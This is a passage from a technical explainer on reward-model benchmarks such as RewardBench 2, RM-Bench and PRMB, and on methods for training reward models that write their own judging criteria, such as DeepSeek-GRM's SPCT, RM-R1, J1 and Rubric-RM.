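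Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to each source's labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used for fitting, and all 21 judges improved. Part of a benchmark score therefore measures whether a reward model's priorities match those behind the labels. The priorities behind the labels can conflict between sources, since longer responses tended to win in one preference dataset and lose in PPE's correctness data. Judges also differed in the attribute judgements themselves. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time. When they disagree about correctness, at least one judge has probably made a mistake, and a correctness label can show which.

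The table summarises the six benchmarks, with PPE's halves on separate rows. RewardBench 2 is the successor to RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Queries | Labels | Size | Domains | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly existing tests | Mixed, with hand checks | 2,985 pairs | Chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | Pairwise accuracy |
| RM-Bench | Existing tests | Correctness | 1,327 queries, 9 comparisons each | Chat, safety, mathematics, programming | Accuracy by style setting |
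| RMB | Real conversations | GPT-4 Turbo's scores | Over 18,000 pairs, plus lists | 49 scenarios for helpfulness and harmlessness | Pairwise and best-of-N accuracy |
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | 16,038 pairs | Open conversation | Pairwise accuracy, ranking of 20 models |
| PPE, correctness | Existing tests | Correctness | 2,555 queries, 32 responses each | Knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, instructions | Pairwise accuracy, best-of-K curves |
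| JudgeBench | Existing tests | Correctness | 350 pairs | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming | Accuracy over both orders |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly new human queries | Mainly correctness | 1,865 queries, usually 4 responses each | Six, listed below | Average of six domain scores |

### Measuring style bias

Liu, Yao and colleagues give an example of style outweighing content. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct description got 4.48. A copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, got 4.47. A longer version with the same error got 4.66.

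To measure this bias, RM-Bench has every response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type). GPT-4o rewrote the responses to produce the variants. Each query then has three chosen and three rejected responses, which make nine comparisons:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
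| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy setting, the right response has the more elaborate style. In the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model unaffected by style would have about the same accuracy in all three. One that rated responses only by how elaborate their style was would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard, for an average of 50%.

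These four reward models from 2024 show different patterns:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average of nearly 40 reward models, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong response looked better. Its accuracy in this hard setting was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. The last two models have almost the same average but opposite biases, since SOLAR did better when the right response was the plainer one. Choosing between them therefore requires the scores for each setting as well as the average.

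The hard setting may overstate the bias in chat, where the concise responses average 40 tokens and the detailed ones at least 350. A reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with one error to a correct answer of two sentences. In programming, the concise versions are only about a fifth shorter, so they leave out less information.

RM-Bench controls for style only when all nine comparisons are used. In the full grid, each style appears equally often among the chosen and the rejected responses, so no rule based on style alone can beat 50%. Cao and colleagues instead used RM-Bench pairs in which clear style differences made the label easy to predict, and several judges reached almost perfect agreement after their weights were refitted.

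### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to replace RewardBench with harder and newer material. About 70% of its 1,865 queries are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots and agreed to share. Most earlier benchmarks reused queries from public tests of language models. Developers use the same tests to evaluate a policy after training, so an apparent link between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's test score could come from the shared queries. Malik and colleagues checked their queries against 20 such tests and found no overlap.

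Outside the Ties domain, every query has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. The six domains test different skills:

| Domain | Queries | What separates right from wrong | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often small | Two language models that had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | A checking program |
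| Mathematics | 183 | The final answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Whether the response handles a risky request properly | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Whether the response answers the question asked | The way the team produced the responses |
| Ties | 102 | Any valid answer against any invalid one | Written and checked by hand |

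In the Focus domain, the wrong responses answer a version of the query that a language model has slightly rewritten. One query asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong responses discuss the effects on international relations, the environmental damage and American public opinion, and each could be a good answer to another question.

The wrong responses in the Factuality domain include both natural mistakes and errors that a model was told to insert. Malik and colleagues found that reward models caught the inserted errors more easily. Benchmarks that rely on inserted errors, as RM-Bench does for chat, may therefore make reward models look better at finding mistakes than they are in practice.

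The team also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Drawing responses from 20 models keeps this from helping one family of reward models too much. The instruction-following domain is an exception, because all four responses to a query come from the same model. The team wanted these responses to be equally good apart from whether they obey the constraint, since it is unclear whether a poor response that obeys it should beat a good one that breaks it.

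#### The Ties score

Some questions have several equally good answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one, and it should not have a strong favourite among the correct ones. The Ties score combines two tests:

$$\text{accuracy:}\quad \min(\text{correct}) > \max(\text{incorrect})$$

$$\text{margin:}\quad \min(\text{correct}) - \max(\text{incorrect}) > \max(\text{correct}) - \min(\text{correct})$$

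The second test requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to exceed the spread among the correct ones. Two invented reward models illustrate the difference:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Blue | Black | Gap | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Passes both tests |
| Second | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Passes only the accuracy test |

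The two models would score the same on ordinary accuracy. In reinforcement learning, however, the second model would reward a policy far more for switching from blue to red than for switching from black to blue. The policy would learn to repeat "red" before it learned to avoid wrong answers.

#### The average

The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many queries each domain has, so one Ties query counts almost five times as much as one Focus query. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, has a published average of 84.1. Weighting each domain by its number of queries would raise it to 88.7, because the model does best on the large Focus and Safety domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model used as a judge, would rise only from 79.5 to 80.4, so Skywork's lead would grow from 4.6 points to 8.3.

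Language models used as judges also need their own scoring rule. Malik and colleagues tried asking each model to pick the best of the four responses and to rate each response separately from 1 to 10, and they report results from whichever method worked better. Ratings often tie, so a judge gets half a point when the right response is in a two-way tie for the top rating, a third of a point in a three-way tie and a quarter in a four-way tie.

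### The arithmetic of difficulty

Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained fell from 88.9 to 72.6 and from 85.9 to 68.0. A good part of the fall is due to the format rather than to harder queries.

Suppose a reward model prefers the right response in 90% of pairs. If its three comparisons on a four-response item were independent, it would pass all of them with probability

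$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

The score falls by 17 points although the model is no worse at any single comparison. The same calculation turns 88.9% into 70.3%, slightly below the first model's actual score of 72.6.

The three comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same score for the right response. A model that assigns random scores to four responses ranks the right one first one time in four, whereas three independent coin flips would all succeed only one time in eight. If the right response's random score exceeds one of the others, it is probably high, and its chance of exceeding a second rises from one half to two thirds.

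The difficulty of the query also affects all three comparisons, and the wrong responses may contain the same error. In one RewardBench 2 item, the query is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right response calls it acute and scalene, and all three wrong responses call it obtuse. A reward model that doesn't penalize this error in one response probably won't penalize it in the others.

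If accuracy averages 90% over the three comparisons, the share of items passed can range from 70%, if no item has more than one failure, to 90%, if the failures always occur together. The share is about 78% if all four scores vary independently around their averages in bell curves of equal width. Treating the three comparisons as independent gives about 73%, so that assumption is only a rough guide and will usually underestimate the four-way score.

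Results on counselling dialogues show the same pattern. In Zhou, Chen and colleagues' *PRMB* (2026), the best reward model preferred the right reply in 86.5% of pairs. If the comparisons were independent, it would rank the right reply above four wrong ones 56% of the time, but it did so 67.0% of the time. This comparison is only approximate because the pairs and the longer lists use different items.

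Because failures cluster, the change of format alone would probably lower scores by less than the calculation assuming independent failures suggests, and harder queries may account for the rest of the drop. Reward models rank similarly on the two versions. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.97, partly because three deliberately weak models widened the range of scores. The correlation was lower among reward models from other developers, possibly because some had tuned their models to the first version.

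### Current scores

No reward model leads in every domain of RewardBench 2. The table shows four of the strongest models that Malik and colleagues list. LMUnit and the last two models in the table are language models used as judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
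| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Every model scores lowest on instruction following. This weakens the case for using a reward model for every kind of query, because a short program can check many of the constraints in instructions without error.

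Language models have improved a good deal since that list. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported results for Kimi-K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its choices matched the labels on 93.5% of their JudgeBench pairs, 83.6% of their RM-Bench pairs and 94.4% of their RewardBench 2 pairs. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench when the benchmark appeared in 2024, but Kimi-K3's score leaves little room for further progress on it.

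The RewardBench 2 figure is not directly comparable with those in the table because Cao and colleagues used one wrong response per item instead of three. If the comparisons were independent, 94.4% on pairs would correspond to 84.1% on four-way items, the same as the Skywork model's average. The true four-way figure is probably higher, but the pair results alone cannot show which model is better.

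The best model of 2024 averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench, and Wu and colleagues' fast-slow model has since reached 88.2% in its always-reasoning mode. The style bias that RM-Bench measures therefore seems to have become a smaller problem, at least on this benchmark's queries.

### Queries that the general benchmarks miss

A reward model can score well on all six benchmarks and still judge poorly on kinds of queries that none of them contain. Newer benchmarks include some of these queries.

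*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge what suits a particular person. Its 2,830 queries concern the arts, lifestyle and society, and each comes with a list of what the person who asked wanted to know. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response to satisfy the list (the "chosen" response) and another to avoid it (the "rejected" response). Human raters gave the chosen responses between 4.84 and 4.93 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. Gemini 3 Flash also achieved the highest accuracy in any domain, 75.9%.

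In these main results, however, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no information about the user, because most reward models are not trained to use a user's history and adding it made their judgements worse. The scores therefore measure how often a general standard of quality agrees with one person's preferences. The chosen responses were also somewhat better in general, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.89 to 4.97, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. This difference may explain some of the accuracy above 50%.

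PRMB covers long courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of psychotherapy. Zhou, Chen and colleagues collected 118 cases of six sessions each from real sessions, textbooks and a synthetic dataset. The reward model sees a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchanges, and judges possible replies. The chosen reply is the counsellor's own. Language models wrote the rejected replies, each with a subtle fault that clients have reported in therapy, such as not listening. Three licensed practitioners who judged 200 pairs agreed with the labels 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

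The PRMB ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2, came 14th of 16 on PRMB, with 73.1% on pairs and 45.6% against four rejected replies. The top model on PRMB, which Malik and colleagues had trained, averaged only 72.8 on RewardBench 2. All three language models tested as judges were less accurate against four rejected replies when asked to reason step by step, which often helps when there is a correct answer. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.7% to 57.8%.

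PRMB may have a shortcut of its own, because different kinds of author wrote the chosen and rejected replies. A reward model could lose points just for favoring the style of modern chatbots, even though the team filtered out replies of unusual length. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to treat a high average on general benchmarks as proof that a reward model is a generalist.

Queries that mix images with text need separate benchmarks because text-only reward models cannot process them. Malik and colleagues list several, including *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models for systems that process both images and language. They also list variants of the original RewardBench that translate its queries into other languages or add typos and paraphrases, to test whether a reward model's judgement stays the same after changes that should not affect it.

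## Training a model to write criteria and judge by them

A generative reward model can judge by criteria that people wrote in advance, or it can write its own for each query. Fixed criteria suit narrow tasks. In Constitutional AI, for example, a language model checks responses against a handwritten list of principles, mostly about avoiding harm, which would not help it judge a poem. Liu and colleagues object that such lists are limited in scope, possibly biased and inflexible.

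DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria, which its developers call principles, for every query. When a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies or metaphors, it wrote four weighted criteria: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). For a request to write a JavaScript function, its criteria were correctness (40%), readability (30%), handling of edge cases (20%) and efficiency (10%).

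The model does not start from a blank page. Its default prompt contains four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), with a description of what earns a high, middling or low score on each. The prompt for training on single responses has three instead: following instructions, clarity and accuracy. The model adds criteria specific to the query before it writes its critique and scores. In symbols, it first samples principles *p₁* to *pₘ* and then a critique *C* that depends on them:

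$$(p_1, \dots, p_m) \sim p_\theta(x, y_1, \dots, y_n), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x, y_1, \dots, y_n, p_1, \dots, p_m)$$

The subscript θ is the same in both expressions because one network writes the criteria and judges by them. The criteria's weights are only text that the model writes for itself, and no program uses them to calculate the score.

The principles depend on the responses as well as the query. In the sourdough example, response C blames dried yeast, which the loaf does not contain. A model that has read C can add a principle about whether the advice applies to sourdough, which it might not have thought of from the query alone.

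### A test of whether criteria help

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues checked whether principles improve a model's judgements. They had GPT-4o write principles and then scores, four times for each test item, and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the correct label. The table compares judges' results with no principles, with principles each judge wrote for itself, and with these "filtered" principles. Chat Hard is a category of RewardBench, and IFEval is the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness.

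| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

The judges' own principles made almost no difference, apart from a gain of 4.9 points for Gemma on Chat Hard. The filtered principles helped in all four cases, by 1.2 to 8.9 points. However, the filter requires the correct answer, so nobody could apply it to new responses. A principle that passes the filter because it led to the right verdict also carries some information about that verdict, so the experiment gives an optimistic estimate of what good principles can add. The results gave Liu and colleagues a reason to train a model to write better principles.

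### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT) trains a model in two stages. The model first imitates judgements that turned out to be right, then writes its own and learns from whether they are right.

The first stage needs examples to imitate. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger general model, queries with one, two or many responses whose quality was already known. It judged each set three times, writing principles, a critique and scores. The team then applied two filters:

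- It rejected every judgement whose scores disagreed with the label.
- It dropped the query altogether if all three judgements were right, because the query was too easy to teach much.

On some queries, DeepSeek-V2.5 never reached the right verdict in three attempts. To get training examples for these, Liu and colleagues used *hinted sampling*, in which they put the correct answer in the prompt, sampled one more judgement, and rejected it only if it was still wrong. With the answer in the prompt, the model could skip the work of finding it, and they noticed that hinted critiques sometimes did this, especially on reasoning tasks. For example, a critique might declare that a proof fails without locating the error, and a model trained to imitate it learns to give confident verdicts without checking the proof.

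The second stage avoids this problem because the model has to reach a verdict unaided. It uses GRPO with the reward model in the place of the policy. For each query and its responses, the model writes a group of four judgements, and a rule compares the scores in each with the label:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } n \geq 2 \text{ and the best response scores above all others} \\ +1 & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and the score equals the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

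Suppose that the label names A as the best of the three sourdough responses, and the model writes these four judgements:

| Scores for A, B and C | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 2 | +1 | A comes first |
| 9, 2, 7 | +1 | A comes first, and the order of the others does not count |
| 8, 8, 2 | −1 | A only ties for first |
| 7, 9, 2 | −1 | B comes first |

The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages equal the rewards. Training makes the first two judgements more likely, even though the second ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. The penalty for ties pushes the model to separate the best response from the rest. If all four judgements had been right, or all four wrong, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from them. For this reason, Liu and colleagues also removed queries that a small model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, judged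 correctly in all three attempts.

The reward depends only on the final scores, not on the quality of the principles or the critique. A principle therefore becomes more likely only because judgements containing it tend to end with the right scores. This makes the method easy to apply, since any preference dataset supplies the labels. But a sensible principle gets a negative reward when a careless critique follows it and leads to the wrong scores.

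#### The penalty for drifting

GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point:

$$\text{objective} = \text{reward term} - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence, *D*_KL, measures how much the current model's word probabilities differ from those of the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found 0.08 the most stable. When β was too small, performance tended to collapse on a few kinds of query, such as RewardBench's Chat category and RMB's harmlessness items, and the model became biased towards other domains.

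The penalty is important for a generalist because it protects skills that the current training examples do not exercise, which a reward based only on correct verdicts does not do. Liu and colleagues also relied on it to preserve the output format, whereas DeepSeek-R1's training used a separate format reward.

#### The training data

The first stage used about 1.25 million examples. Only 186,000 of them were judgements, and the other 1.07 million were general instruction data from DeepSeek's own collection. The second stage used 237,000 examples from the same sources as the judgements, a mixture of internal data and five public datasets:

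- MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems
- UltraFeedback, general responses with ratings from a language model
- OffsetBias, pairs designed to counter common biases of judges
- Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a collection of preference pairs
- HelpSteer2-Preference, human preferences with a label for how strong each one is

The team relabelled part of UltraFeedback because its quality was poor. They made the MATH pairs by sampling solutions and checking the final answers with a program. For single responses, they used only questions with checkable answers and labelled each response 1 or 0. DeepSeek-GRM was therefore not trained to rate a single poem or letter, although it accepts one as input.

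On 128 Nvidia A100 processors, the first stage took 19.2 hours and the second 15.6 hours.

### What each part of the training contributes

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, with one judgement per item.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.9 |
| Without principles | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the sampled judgements of the first stage | 68.7 |
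| First stage only | 68.8 |
| First stage, without hinted judgements | 68.0 |
| First stage, without unhinted judgements | 67.4 |
| First stage, without either kind of judgement | 66.1 |
| First stage, without general instruction data | 63.3 |

Leaving out the principles lowers the overall score by 2.4 points. The drop is largest on RewardBench, at 4.0 points, and between 1.6 and 1.9 on the other three benchmarks. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of writing principles, because a model that skips them also writes less before it gives its scores. Part of the drop may come from having less room to reason.

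A model trained only on general instruction data scored 66.1. Adding the first stage, training on sampled judgements, raised the score to 68.8. Adding only the second stage, reinforcement learning, raised it to 68.7, and adding both raised it to 69.9. Either stage alone gives most of the benefit, and adding the other gains only about a point. Removing the unhinted judgements lowered the score by 1.4 points, while removing the hinted ones lowered it by 0.8, which fits the problem with shortcuts.

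The lowest figure, 63.3, belongs to a model that had only the first stage, so it should be compared with 68.8 rather than the full method's 69.9. The 5.5-point loss is still the largest in the table. Training started from the pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Without the general data, accuracy on PPE Correctness fell to 51.5%, barely above chance. A reward model apparently needs to be a competent assistant before it can judge well, and that competence accounts for more of DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy than the principles do.

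Reinforcement learning also made the model's judgements longer, mainly in RewardBench's Reasoning category. They stayed about the same length for Chat and became slightly shorter for Safety. The rule does not reward length, so the model seems to have learned where additional checking helps.

### Transfer to other judges and domains

DeepSeek-GRM's principles can also help another judge. When Liu and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% on Chat Hard and from 56.0% to 58.3% on IFEval. That was slightly better than GPT-4o did with its own filtered principles (77.8% and 57.5%), even though DeepSeek-GRM had not used the labels of the test items. GPT-4o's filtered principles lowered DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy from 78.3% to 77.0% on Chat Hard and from 59.8% to 58.5% on IFEval. These are small differences on two subsets, but they suggest that training taught DeepSeek-GRM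 to write useful criteria and that it applies its own criteria better than another model's.

A second experiment tested whether what the model learns in one domain carries over to others. Liu and colleagues removed all the MATH data and repeated the training at two model sizes:

| RewardBench category | 27B, full data | 27B, no MATH | 16B, full data | 16B, no MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.1 | 96.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
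| Chat Hard | 78.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 63.4 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Reasoning | 83.8 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 74.3 |
| Average | 86.0 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

Mathematics data helped most on Chat Hard, which contains difficult conversational pairs, and slightly hurt performance on easy chat. This shows that data from one domain can improve judgement in another, but the experiment does not test an entirely unfamiliar domain, because the remaining training data still included general preference data. One explanation for the improvement is that checking solutions trains the model to look for errors rather than favour answers that sound confident.

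### RM-R1: solving first or writing a rubric

Other methods from the same period also train reward models by rewarding correct verdicts, but they organise the reasoning differently. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a pairwise model that first classifies a query as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, which includes safety, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and compares the two responses on each item. For reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself and then checks the responses against its solution.

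Training again has two stages. The model first imitates about 8,700 written judgements by stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then learns through GRPO, with a reward of +1 for choosing the right response and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

A question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease shows what the first stage adds. One response listed eleven symptoms, some not typical of the disease, and the other listed seven and explained them. A version of the model trained without the imitation stage chose the longer list, citing its range. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight (40%), identified the doubtful symptoms and chose the shorter list.

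Chen and colleagues also measured each addition on RewardBench with a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Original model with a prompt | 85.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 89.5 |
| With rubrics as well | 90.1 |
| With the chat or reasoning decision as well | 90.8 |
| With imitation of stronger models first (the full RM-R1) | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning adds 3.7 of the 5.6 points, and rubrics add 0.6. Chen and colleagues call every component indispensable, which is a strong claim for gains this small. But RewardBench may be too easy to reveal the differences. A version trained to give only the verdict, without reasoning, nearly matched RM-R1 there (90.9 against 91.4) but fell well behind on RMB (65.9 against 73.0).

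Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the idea behind the chat and reasoning split in *Beyond Length Scaling*. They rewrote the same kind of training judgements in two ways. "Breadth" judgements merge the criteria from several sampled judgements to cover more aspects of quality. "Depth" judgements contain a solution to the task, followed by an assessment of the responses on at most about three criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each kind, and on a mixture that used breadth judgements for preference queries and depth judgements for queries with a correct answer. The columns give accuracy on benchmark items of each type, before and after reinforcement learning.

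| Training judgements | Preference, before | Correctness, before | Preference, after | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixture | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, using more criteria improved judgments of preference but worsened judgments of correctness. After it, depth had caught up with breadth on preference, but breadth was still far behind on correctness. A long list of criteria can distract a judge from a single decisive error, and rewarding correct verdicts did not fix this. The mixture of breadth and depth did best throughout, which supports RM-R1's decision to treat the two kinds of query differently.

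### J1: rewarding only the verdict

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to choose the better of two responses, without requiring criteria. The training data consisted of 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 from real chatbot queries and 5,000 from MATH. For each chatbot query, a language model wrote a distorted version and answered that, which gave a response known to be worse. For MATH, the rejected response had a wrong final answer. The model received a reward of 1 for choosing the better response and 0 otherwise.

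During training, the models began to list evaluation criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried prompting the 8-billion-parameter model to plan its evaluation first. With this prompt, the model did slightly better on three of six benchmarks and slightly worse on the other three. Models may therefore not need explicit instructions to write criteria if the training signal is strong enough.

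J1 also tests a reward meant to reduce order bias, which gives the model a point only if it picks the right response in both orders of the pair. With this reward, the share of PPE Correctness pairs that the 8-billion-parameter model judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. A pointwise version, which scored each response in a separate run and was rewarded when the preferred response got the higher score, reached 53.8%. It learned to rate single responses from preference pairs, without the checkable answers that DeepSeek-GRM's training needed. With 70 billion parameters, the pointwise version's lead over the ordinary pairwise one was smaller (65.0% against 61.2%).

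Whitehouse and colleagues also tried deducting a point for wrong verdicts, as SPCT and RM-R1 do. In standard GRPO, this should make no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change. If three of four verdicts are right, for example, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1. Yet the resulting model scored 2.6 points lower on RM-Bench and 6.3 points lower on a 205-pair test of instruction following. On RewardBench and PPE, it differed by at most 0.3 points. Unless the training departed from the standard formula, chance probably explains most of these differences. If so, a gain of two or three points on a single benchmark is weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

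### Rubric-RM: a separate rubric writer

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. The first writes a rubric from the query alone, and the second uses the rubric to pick the better of two responses. The system, Rubric-RM, uses Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B for both.

To make training data, the team showed GPT-4.1 Mini a query with its chosen and rejected responses, and asked for two kinds of criteria. Hard rules are explicit requirements in the query. Principles are general qualities that explain why the chosen response is better, and the team instructed the model not to mention the topic in them. A language model then judged the pair using these criteria as a rubric, and the team kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the label. The team trained both parts of Rubric-RM to imitate the remaining examples, without reinforcement learning.

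One RewardBench item calls for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM listed this limit as a hard rule, checked it first and rejected the longer response, which broke it. Two other trained judges chose that response.

Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% over ten sets of benchmark items, compared with 57.7% for Qwen-3-8B, which wrote rubrics and judged by them without further training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rubrics, because training also improved the judge. A rubric that depends only on the query has a practical advantage because a developer can store it and reuse it for every response to that query, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles each time it judges.

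The four recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | Source of the criteria | What training rewards or imitates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPCT | The reward model, after reading the responses | Correct judgements, then +1 or −1 for the scores | A score for each response |
| RM-R1 | The reward model, for chat queries only | Stronger models' judgements, then +1 or −1 for the verdict | The better of two |
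| J1 | The reward model, if it chooses to write any | 1 or 0 for the verdict, optionally in both orders | The better of two, or a score |
| Rubric-RM | A separate model that reads only the query | Rubrics and judgements that agree with the labels | The better of two |

In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' comparison on five benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM averaged 74.7, compared with 70.1 for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 65.2 for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. The three differ in base model and training data as well as in training method, so the ranking does not show which method is best.

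### Whether a stronger author writes better rubrics

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, observes that rubric-based methods differ mainly in whether the criteria come from people, another model or the reward model itself. The obvious way to improve a small judge is to give it a rubric written by a stronger author. A test of this should keep the judge the same and change only the rubric's author.

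*RubricBench* (2026) compares judges that use their own rubrics with the same judges using rubrics written by people. The judges were less accurate with their own rubrics, and more computation at judging time did not close the gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes the self-written baseline on this benchmark. The model reads only the query, writes four to seven questions that a reader could check independently, and then judges both responses by them.

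Self-written rubrics can even be worse than none. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the best response in 57.04% of RewardBench 2 items without a rubric and in 50.63% with its own. A system trained for the purpose, Rubric-ARM-8B, also did better when its judge ignored its rubric writer. *C2* (2026) helps to explain this. It measures how much a rubric *r* changes the probability that a trained judge gives to the correct label *l* for a comparison *c*:

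$$\Delta = p(l \mid c, r) - p(l \mid c)$$

Δ was close to zero for most self-written rubrics. For one of the two base models, harmful rubrics clearly outnumbered helpful ones. On RM-Bench's hard setting, good rubrics raised accuracy and poor ones made it lower than with no rubric, so averaging over all rubrics hides both effects.

There is less evidence on having stronger models write the rubrics. Liu, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini write rubrics for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to use as a judge. The judge's accuracy averaged 71.3% with the rubrics and 64.9% without them. About 70% of the gain came from two of the ten sets of items, RewardBench 2's instruction-following and focus domains, where a list of requirements is especially useful. On RewardBench's Chat category, the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. The experiment did not test Flash-Lite with rubrics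 it wrote itself, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from having a stronger model write the rubrics rather than from having rubrics at all.

In the transfer test by Liu and colleagues, which kept the judge fixed, GPT-4o judged more accurately with principles from DeepSeek-GRM, a smaller model trained for the task, than with its own. Training for the task can therefore matter more than general ability. Seeing the responses may matter too. *Beyond Rubrics* lists writing the rubric without seeing the responses as a weakness of current methods, and *Rubricon* (2026) describes several newer methods that derive criteria from differences between candidate responses. Criteria written this way are more specific, though a model could choose criteria that favour the response it already prefers.

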